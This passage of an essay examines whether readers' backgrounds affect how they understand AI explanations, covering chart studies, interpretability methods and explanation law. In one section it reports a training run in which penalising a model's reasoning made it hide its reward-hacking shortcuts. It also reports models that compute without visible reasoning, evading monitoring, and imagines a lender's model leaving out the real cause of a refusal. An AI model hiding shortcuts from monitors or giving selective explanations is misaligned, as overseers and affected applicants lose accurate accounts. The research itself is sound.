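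The display divided each feature, such as temperature, into ranges. The colour of each range showed how strongly its values pushed the output towards or away from a class. A square on top showed how many of the model's rules used that range. All three specialists found the colours fairly easy to interpret, but the weather expert had more trouble connecting them with the squares.

The display can be confusing because a feature with a large square appears in many rules but may have little effect. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A tree can test a feature near the start, where the result affects many cases, or at the end of a long branch that few cases reach. Both tests add to the number of rules. The minimum height of the icy region, for example, appeared in many rules, but its colours were mostly pale, indicating small effects. Someone who has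 built decision trees would probably suspect the reason, while a weather expert could still wonder why the two parts of the display seemed inconsistent.

With three people and one session each, the study illustrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is. Knowing the methods was not enough for full understanding either. Two of the three specialists were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction, so at least one of them was a visualisation expert. All three could see which features mattered but found it harder to see how they worked together. They suggested to Kathirgamanathan and colleagues that a written summary might help readers who do not know the methods.

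### Adding text to the charts

Language models can now write such summaries cheaply. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested summaries of this kind on 128 people recruited online. Each person saw seven explanation charts twice, once alone and once with a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The texts described what the model being explained was for, how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and why that was useful.

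After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction. With the text, average self-rated understanding rose by 0.35, from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust rose by 0.26. Both effects were highly significant and appeared for all seven charts. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar. Both ratings also rose in an earlier run with 63 people and an older language model.

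Truss and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood the charts better. The loan default study by Chromik and colleagues showed that people can feel they understand a model and still predict its outputs poorly, so the rise in trust is not necessarily an improvement. If the texts had helped people judge each prediction, we would expect trust to rise for good predictions and fall for bad ones. The study did not compare trust in good and bad predictions, so the higher trust could be deserved or undeserved.

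One of the texts shows how trust might rise without better understanding. It accompanied an image of a circuit board on which bright patches marked suspected faults. The text gave useful advice, including a warning that the patches showed where the model had found something unusual but not why. It also said that similar images had helped inspectors in an earlier study find 93% of defects instead of 82%. The researchers had asked the language model to include such figures where available. These figures are a reason to trust the system, but they don't help anyone understand the board in front of them. Of the seven charts, this one had the largest gain in felt understanding, about 0.53.

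People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most in both felt understanding and trust. The texts may have made up for a missing background, but frequent users tended to give higher ratings anyway, which left them less room to go up on a five-point scale. Also, 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly. This seems very high for people recruited online without any requirement for technical experience, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. Unlike frequent users of explanation tools, frequent users of AI in general gained more trust from the texts than other participants did, so the effect of "experience with AI" depends on the kind of experience.

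Other studies found that text is popular, especially with people who find the charts hard. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people felt they understood SHAP charts better with a text beside them, and better still when the text was tailored to the context. Doctors saw little difference between a general text and a tailored one, and wanted any text to be short. The doctors were experts in medicine, not machine learning, so domain knowledge may have been enough for them to feel comfortable with these charts.

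*Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) compared a SHAP chart of a battery's health with a chatbot's account of the same numbers. People preferred the chatbot whatever their level of machine learning knowledge, although those who knew less had more trouble with the chart. Everyone saw the chart first, so they already knew something about the case when they read the text, which could have made the text seem clearer than it would have on its own.

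Even highly educated readers can find these charts difficult. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations European data protection law requires. One called a SHAP chart "too difficult for me", and another recommended more detail or examples because they usually understood written text better than plots. Two warned that such charts could mislead.

A text explanation written from a chart can be wrong because the chart misrepresents the model or because the text misrepresents the chart. If a LIME chart leaves out a small postcode effect, a language model that sees only the chart might write that the decision depended only on income, debt and missed payments. The applicant, who needs the text more than a data scientist does, is much less likely to notice the mistake.

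### Whether a stronger background prevents mistakes

A background in machine learning helps readers avoid some mistakes more than others. Suppose the lender charts the contributions to the refused applicant's score, and the bar for missed payments is −1.6. A reader who takes this to mean 1.6 percentage points will badly underestimate the effect. With no missed payments, the score would be 1.0 and the chance of repayment would be 73% instead of 35%. The survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that people with more experience are less likely to make this kind of error, but even they may not know what the scale means unless somebody tells them.

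Suppose the lender accidentally swapped two labels, so that the chart shows −2.0 for income and +2.0 for the debt ratio. The bars still add up to the right score. A data scientist who has the formula can multiply 0.05 by 40 and see that income should be +2.0. Without the formula, they may do no better than the people who accepted the rearranged census charts. A loan officer has a good chance of noticing the problem even without the formula, because it would be strange for heavy credit card use to help an application.

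Neither of them would notice that a missed payment was the bank's error, because the chart would be faithful to the model and correctly labelled. The applicant could notice, but only if they understood enough of the chart to see that the payment counted against them.

More background can also bring new mistakes. The students who saw the robots' numbers thought they could use them to debug the program. Few people outside the field would have thought of this. Some of the data scientists trusted SHAP partly because it was popular and publicly available. A loan applicant who has never heard of SHAP will not trust it for that reason, but may be impressed by the numbers because they are hard to understand.

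On balance, people with more machine learning experience seem to read technical charts better and to be somewhat more cautious about the models behind them. There is much weaker evidence that experience helps them notice a false explanation or a fault in the data. Most of the studies compare people who already differed in many ways, so other differences, such as general skill with numbers, could partly explain even the advantages in chart reading and caution.

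*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a better test for people who are not AI experts. Three image classifiers give the same answers for five pictures but with different explanations, and the participant has to pick the classifier that will be most accurate on new pictures. Because the answers are identical, only the explanations can help. But the researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so someone could do well just by picking the explanation that looked most sensible. That strategy would fail with an inaccurate model whose explanations looked good.

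To isolate the effect of background, researchers could teach a random half of a group of loan officers to read SHAP charts, then show everyone a mix of correct and mislabelled charts. If the trained officers caught more of the mislabelled charts, the training would be the likely reason. Finding no difference would not rule out benefits that take years of machine learning work to develop, since the training would last only a few hours.

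## Language models: text anyone can read and diagrams for specialists

A SHAP chart takes some training to read, but a paragraph of ordinary English does not. Language models, which are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time, can write such paragraphs about their own answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model, which wrote this about the refused applicant:

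> The income is modest. Half of the available credit is in use and there are two missed payments. The risk is too high, so refuse.

The applicant can understand every word, but the text explains the model only if these facts produced the refusal. Diagrams of a model's internal computation may represent it much more accurately, but few people can read them.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

A language model takes in its own earlier text as it produces each new piece, so written steps can help it reach an answer, much as notes help someone multiply two long numbers. The steps can also have no effect on the answer. The lender's model might be set to refuse an applicant because of their postcode before it writes anything, and then produce reasons that suit a refusal. A developer can test for this by changing only the postcode. If the decision changes and the text still mentions only income,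 card use and missed payments, the text has left out a cause of the decision.

AI safety researchers value a model's written reasoning because people can search it for signs that the model is about to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could make it less useful.

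Google made a decision of this kind by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. The penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

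Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The problem would have grown, but someone who counted the words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. But the penalty probably caused the change, because in a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

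The reasoning became less faithful but presumably stayed as easy to read. A machine learning background would not have helped a reader much, because the information was missing from the text. An expert might know that such omissions happen, but would still have to examine the solutions to find them.

Models also need written steps less than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this among several changes that make models harder to oversee. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was problems that take such students about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability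 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better prediction of text in early training and to some changes in network design, so it will probably keep growing.

### One sum, explained twice

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the gap between a model's account of its computation and the computation itself. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

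The researchers also made an attribution graph, which is a diagram of boxes and arrows showing which parts of a network influenced which others on the way to an output. This is a typical product of mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains networks by their internal parts and steps. In simplified form, the graph for this sum runs as follows:

1. Some components respond to the rough size of each number and others to its last digit.
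2. On one path, a component for "something near 36 plus something near 60" strengthens components for a sum near 92.
3. On the other path, a component for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" strengthens components for a sum ending in 5.
4. The two results meet. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The graph shows no carrying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation and the algorithm that achieves it. Claude's account is right about the goal and describes an algorithm that works, but not the one in the graph. The account presumably comes from the many human explanations of addition in the training data. A teacher would accept it as correct, and it would help an adult learn to add more than the graph would.

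Following the graph takes more than arithmetic. The reader has to know several things that the boxes and arrows do not show:

- **What a "feature" is.** Researchers call each component a feature. In a loan model, a feature is a fact about the applicant that goes into the model. A bank's data scientist could therefore misread the diagram because of their training.
- **What the diagram describes.** Individual neurons in large language models often respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute with 30 million components to reproduce the work of Claude's neurons, and they traced the sum through the substitute. Rudin's warning about using a second model to explain the first applies here, so the researchers had to check their results against Claude itself.
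- **What an arrow means.** It stands for a direct influence on this particular input. A different question may produce a quite different graph.
- **What is missing.** The researchers remove weak influences and combine related components by hand, so a single box may stand for many of them.

Even specialists often fail to understand a model's behavior from these diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), adds that understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for an input of a few dozen words. A refused applicant with a few weeks to complain might have time to study a graph but lack the training to understand it.

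Most outsiders could not make such a graph either. Orgad and colleagues point out that users of these methods must understand model internals deeply and know specialised software, and that most of the methods need direct access to a network's weights. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret, so even an auditor with the skills would need the company's cooperation.

### Who writes the labels

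The phrase "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" makes the graph look almost as readable as Claude's own account. The researchers wrote this phrase after looking at the inputs on which the component was most active; they did not find it inside the network.

The researchers could check their labels unusually well for addition. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted on a grid where each component was active. A component that tracks the total produces a diagonal stripe, because sums such as 40 + 55 and 41 + 54 have the same total. One that tracks a pair of last digits produces separate dots, ten apart. If a label were wrong, some active points would fall outside the pattern it predicts.

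In another of the paper's graphs, Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and components labelled "Texas" help to produce the answer, Austin. The researchers couldn't plot the components' responses to every possible sentence about Texas on a grid, so they suppressed these components and activated ones for California instead. Claude then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the components give the rest of the network information about which state is in question, but weaker evidence that they match everything people mean by "Texas" or that they do nothing else.

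A familiar word can make people overconfident about such a match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a neuron that OpenAI described in 2017 as a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They think the label is not bad at first glance. But it encourages researchers to assume that the network's category is the human one, when the two probably differ in ways nobody has studied. A lay reader who sees only the label is in a worse position, because they cannot look at the examples behind it.

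Large models have too many components for people to label by hand, so researchers also use language models to label them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. They scored the description by how closely these predictions matched the real activity, with 1 as the highest score.

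This is forward simulation with GPT-4 in place of the human reader. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The low rate may reflect poor descriptions or neurons that have no short description. A high score shows only that GPT-4 could use the description, and a loan officer might not be able to.

### Turning internal states into sentences

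Newer methods give explanations in text instead of diagrams. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. A person could ask what the other model is about to output or whether it is concealing information. Orgad and colleagues want translations of roughly this kind. They argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features, and gains little from a list of pixels.

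Fluent answers aren't necessarily correct, so the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. For example, one model had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and a second model had to name the word from the first one's internal activity. The second model could also recover facts that extra training had put into a model but that didn't appear in the text that model was reading. On four such tasks, the best versions of the method did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

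Unlike a test with a planted secret, most questions that people want to ask have no clear right answer. If the applicant asked why the lender's model refused the loan, the second model might reply "because of the missed payments". That could be a reading of the internal activity or just a sensible guess about loans, and the developer would have to intervene on the lender's model to find out which. So these sentences let readers without a machine learning background read about what happens inside a network, but those readers still depend on specialists to tell them when the sentences are true.

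### New words for machine concepts

All of these methods translate into words that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think this can't be enough, because people and machines divide the world up differently. Their example is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move may have followed a general pattern that Go players had no name for, and the researchers say that nobody has understood it yet.

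They propose inventing new words for such concepts. A good word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. A complete description of a network's arithmetic is too specific to be useful in many situations, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is almost too general to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people might be able to describe any concept they understand in a long enough phrase of existing words. They ask readers to imagine describing a house each time instead of saying "house". Without the short word, nobody would have come up with "houseboat" or "courthouse". The term "credit utilisation" is similarly useful to lenders, whose staff would otherwise have to say "the share of the applicant's available credit already in use" in every conversation.

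Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers put the new word into a set of instructions and pair each instruction with two responses, one that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. Training then adjusts the new word's numbers so that the model favours the fitting response. The model's other weights stay the same, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

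The "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". In the tests, Google's Gemma model never met the length requirement with "ensure" but did so much more often with the new word.

To train a "diversity" word that would make answers more varied, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write several different responses to each instruction. They then trained the word to favour a fresh response over the previous one. As a test, they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within 10 guesses about 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses far more varied.

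These two experiments show that people can teach a model a human concept, but they don't help anyone understand the model, because people already knew what length and variety were. Only one experiment tried to learn a concept from the model, namely Gemma's own concept of a good response. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each instruction, and the researchers trained a word to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest. When they asked for a recipe for tiramisu that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it declined to provide unsafe recipes, although the researchers had not asked for any. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma had scored lowest.

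That result teaches people a little about Gemma. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and people had to work out what the word meant by trying it and reading the model's output. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. At first, the new word only gives people a way to refer to a concept, and its numbers mean no more to them than any other weights.

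### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. The study used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

Before each move, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the choice, and that the concept corresponds to a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, much like the loan model's score. They searched for weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at each step, while keeping as many weights as possible at zero. To find difficult ideas, they used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

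The researchers first tested whether the resulting concepts could be taught to a less trained version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the same moves as the full version. They trained this student on positions that illustrated a concept and then tested it on new ones. They discarded the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test. For the rest, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

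The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between people. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. "Novel" here means poorly represented in those human games, so a player may still have had the idea before.

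Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices and tried again on further positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one of the paper's example positions, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

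The result is encouraging for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the hope that people can understand what networks learn. But the researchers tested only four grandmasters and compared each with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without any verbal definition. Choosing the right move is a prediction test, and the experiment with coloured curves showed that people can pass such a test without being able to state the rule. The grandmasters' comments did suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

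### Changing the reader

Most work on explanation tries to find terms that suit the reader. The AlphaZero study instead taught people the machine's concepts unchanged. New words for machine concepts would require the same kind of learning. Been Kim, who wrote the common definition of interpretability with Doshi-Velez, co-authored both the AlphaZero study and the paper on new words.

The obvious objection is that this narrows the audience. Schut and colleagues chose champions partly because a teacher can help only learners who are already close to understanding, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. An ordinary club player would probably have learned little from the same positions. Similarly, a concept that only a few expert credit analysts could learn would not help the refused applicant.

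However, a concept that only a few experts understand at first can spread as they teach it to others. Chess beginners now learn in minutes what a "fork" is (one piece attacking two others at once), but somebody once had to discover it. A grandmaster who has understood one of AlphaZero's ideas may be able to teach it to weaker players in terms they know. Similarly, doctors could learn a new concept from a diagnostic model and explain it to their patients. This takes time, and each person who passes the concept on can introduce mistakes. It is therefore more promising for medicine and science, where knowledge builds up over years, than for someone who has to challenge a decision this month.

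### Explanations that adjust to the listener

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a large language model (LLM) could also teach people about itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes "agentic interpretability", in which a person learns about a model by talking to it over several turns. The model estimates what the person already knows and adjusts its explanations accordingly, and the person gradually gets better at anticipating what the model does.

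With this approach, the lender would no longer have to guess in advance which terms its readers understand, as it does with letters and charts. Suppose the lender's model tells the applicant that their credit utilisation is too high, and the applicant replies that they hardly ever use their card. The reply shows that the applicant has misunderstood the term, and the model can explain it. With a data scientist, the model could skip that explanation and discuss the weights.

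Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation gives up some completeness to be interactive. It also relies on a cooperative model, so they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work in which the model may be deceptive. They also note that it is hard to evaluate because each person's questions change the explanation, so two people seldom judge the same one.

A more ordinary risk needs no deception. Suppose applicants who mention discrimination tend to calm down when they hear about their missed payments, and the lender's model has learned this from past conversations. It may then stress missed payments to such applicants even when the postcode decided the case. The explanation would be clear, polite and well suited to the listener, but it would leave out the one fact the listener was looking for. A standard letter with the same omission would go to everybody, and somebody would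 eventually compare it with the decisions.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of these conversations. The texts that Truss and colleagues added to charts raised people's trust, but nobody tested whether understanding improved. A lender could ask applicants, before and after the conversation, to predict the model's decisions on altered applications, including one with a different postcode. Someone who had learned only about missed payments would predict that the new postcode made no difference, and running the model on that application would show they were wrong.

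The choice of test matters even more if developers also use it for training. If they reward a model for explanations that listeners rate highly, they train what the model says, and Google's accident shows that a model's words can change without any improvement in the behavior they are supposed to describe. Rewarding explanations that help listeners predict the model's behavior correctly would be safer, but collecting predictions takes much longer than collecting ratings out of five.

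## Which reader the law has in mind

A lender can often decide who should understand its explanations, but some laws limit that choice. When the law requires a lender to explain a refusal, the explanation is usually for the applicant. European and American rules differ in what the applicant is assumed to know and in whether anyone else can see more than the applicant can.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

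The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria sent CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Contrary to the assessment, the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

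An Austrian court held in 2019 that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company told her nothing more, and the case reached the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

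A list like this would be a powerful check on the loan model if it included each applicant's data. The score depends on four unknown numbers, the constant and three weights, so anyone with the data and exact scores of four sufficiently different applicants could work out the whole formula. That is also why a company might call the list a trade secret. But few applicants could solve the four equations without help, so the list is more useful to experts than to them.

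The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to disclose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 12 requires companies to provide it concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. Article 22 lets people contest such decisions.

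The sense of "meaningful" varies between translations. The Court noted that the Dutch version stresses usefulness and the Romanian one relevance, while the English and German words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation would have to be both useful to the applicant and clear enough for them to follow.

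The Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and what it produced, because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company that only hands over "a complex mathematical formula" does not meet its duty to explain. Describing every step in detail does not meet it either, because neither answer is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

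### Applying the ruling to the loan model

Suppose the lender sent the refused applicant the formula for z and nothing else. The lender could argue that a formula with three features is not complex, since anyone who remembers school algebra can use it. But many applicants would not know what z was, that income is in thousands or that the cut-off is zero, so the bare formula would probably fail the plain-language requirement. Adding a worked example and a few sentences of explanation would make it much more likely to pass. The Court did not specify whether a company must write for the particular applicant or for a typical one.

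The counterfactual explanation is more promising. The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. "One missed payment fewer would have been enough" is such a statement, but it may not be sufficient alone. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and this sentence mentions neither income nor the debt ratio. The earlier letter to the applicant gave a change for all three features, so it would do better.

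The requirement to identify the data matters most when a lender would rather not mention some of it. A letter that truthfully gave a sufficient income but left out a postcode effect would not satisfy the ruling. The chatbot's false claim about length of residence would not satisfy it either, because a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied".

People also have a right to see the data a company holds about them and check that it is correct. An applicant whose record shows a missed payment because of a bank error needs this right more than an explanation of the model's weights.

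The ruling covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers the score and then makes a real decision, the applicant may have to rely on a different law.

### Two readers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for organisations that use high-risk systems, which it calls deployers, and for the people affected by their decisions. Under Article 13, a system's developer must give deployers the information they need to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles affected people to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A lender that buys its model therefore receives information from the developer under Article 13 and may have to explain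 its decisions to applicants under Article 86. Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, so it can apply where a loan officer has the final say.

Of these articles, only Article 86 applies at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the group of systems that includes credit assessment, Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone.

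Article 86 may be of little use to a loan applicant yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Another provision exempts systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, a private lender that uses the loan model today has no duty under Article 86, and it may never have one if it keeps the same design. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so the exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

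The amendment also weakened Article 4, which concerns readers' backgrounds. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The duty covers loan officers who work with the model but not the applicants who receive the letters.

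### Reasons without directions

American lenders must also give reasons for refusing credit, under a rule called Regulation B. Its text, in *§ 1002.9 Notifications* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can include them in its letter or tell applicants that they have a right to request them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

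However, the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But it must name the factors that actually mattered, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the interpretation.

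A letter to the refused applicant could therefore list only "missed payments, income, debt ratio". The applicant would have to work out which way each factor counts and how much it would have to change. This is easy enough for missed payments but harder for a term that applicants may misunderstand, such as "credit utilisation".

The reasons can also depend on which permitted method the lender uses to choose them. One method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. In the earlier example, this shows that missed payments lower the score most, followed by income and then the debt ratio. Another method uses the average of applicants who only just passed. Suppose they average an income of 35, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 1.25 missed payments, which gives a score of 0.15. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 0.6 points for missed payments and 0.4 for the debt ratio, but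 gains 0.25 for income. Income, the second most important reason under the first method, is therefore no longer a reason. An applicant who receives only the list of reasons could not tell that it depends on the method.

A 2026 revision of Regulation B kept the duty to give reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the main changes took effect on 21 July and concern other matters. One of them removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one protected group more than others, even unintentionally. An expert can still look for such a pattern, but it is no longer grounds for a challenge under this rule.

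According to the National Consumer Law Center, the CFPB also withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which was about giving reasons when lenders use complex algorithms, in May 2025. The rule that the circular interpreted remains in force and has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

Colorado will soon go further in one respect. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. This would help the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment, who might learn little from being told only "missed payments".

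### NIST's intended reader

NIST's principles for explainable AI are not law, but of these texts, they are the clearest about how readers differ. In the final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it. They expect this to depend on people's prior knowledge, their purpose in seeking the explanation and their experience with the system. An explanation that suits a new loan officer may therefore be too basic for the same officer a year later. The 2021 text appears to be the latest version.

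Phillips and colleagues keep accuracy as a separate principle, as in the 2020 draft, but allow the level of detail to vary. They compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding differently to a colleague, a student and friends. The lender could likewise send the formula to a data scientist and the letter to the applicant, and both could be accurate.

These texts assume quite different things about their readers:

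| Text | Reader | What the reader needs to know | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court interprets it | A person subject to an automated decision | Plain language and their own circumstances | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that uses the system | Enough to interpret its output and use it properly | Postponed to December 2027 for credit assessment |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | Not stated | In force, but may not reach systems already in use |
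| Regulation B | A credit applicant | What each factor means and which way it counts | In force |
| NIST's principles | Whoever the explanation is for | Varies with the reader | Voluntary |

None of them requires a lender to test whether readers understand its letters. Phillips and colleagues describe measuring meaningfulness as ongoing work. A lender can therefore decide that a letter is clear by asking its own lawyers, who have read many such letters.

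### Can a simple explanation support an expert challenge?

An explanation that everyone can follow may leave out what an expert needs to contest a decision. CK's case supports this objection. "Equal weighting" is a simple phrase, but neither she nor an expert could have used it to check her score. The Vienna court believed that the score could be checked only with the formula and the other items on its expert's list. If the refused applicant's letter wrongly said that an income of 48 would have been enough, the applicant could not detect the error. An expert with the formula would see that this income would raise the score by only 0.4, to −0.2.

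If they contain exact figures, simple explanations can be more useful to experts than the objection implies. For example, an expert can infer from the changes listed in the applicant's letter that an extra 12,000 of income counts as much as lowering the debt ratio by 0.15.

Suppose a consumer group collects letters from many applicants. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment, and the lender says that an income of 56 would have been enough. Another applicant with the same three figures got the loan. The lender must have used something else, such as the postcode, or made a mistake. The group can discover this without seeing the formula, and each applicant only has to read a short letter. The group could not do the same with American notices that only name the factors.

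Still, letters can't replace full access for someone who has to establish how a model works. The usual reply is that different duties can serve different readers, and European law partly does this. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. Authorities can also demand any information they need for their own investigations.

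The AI Act gives a similar role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can ask the authorities that supervise AI systems for documents that the Act requires, "in accessible language and machine-readable format". For credit models, though, the duties to produce most of these documents have been postponed to December 2027.

This arrangement is better than sending everyone a technical report, but it leaves the applicant's own expert without an automatic right to the formula. It also depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. CK had a good clue, because the operator had refused her even though her credit was very good according to the company's information. An applicant who receives a plausible but false reason may never complain, and then no court will appoint an expert. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision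 making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For most people, such an explanation has to make clear when to ask for help.

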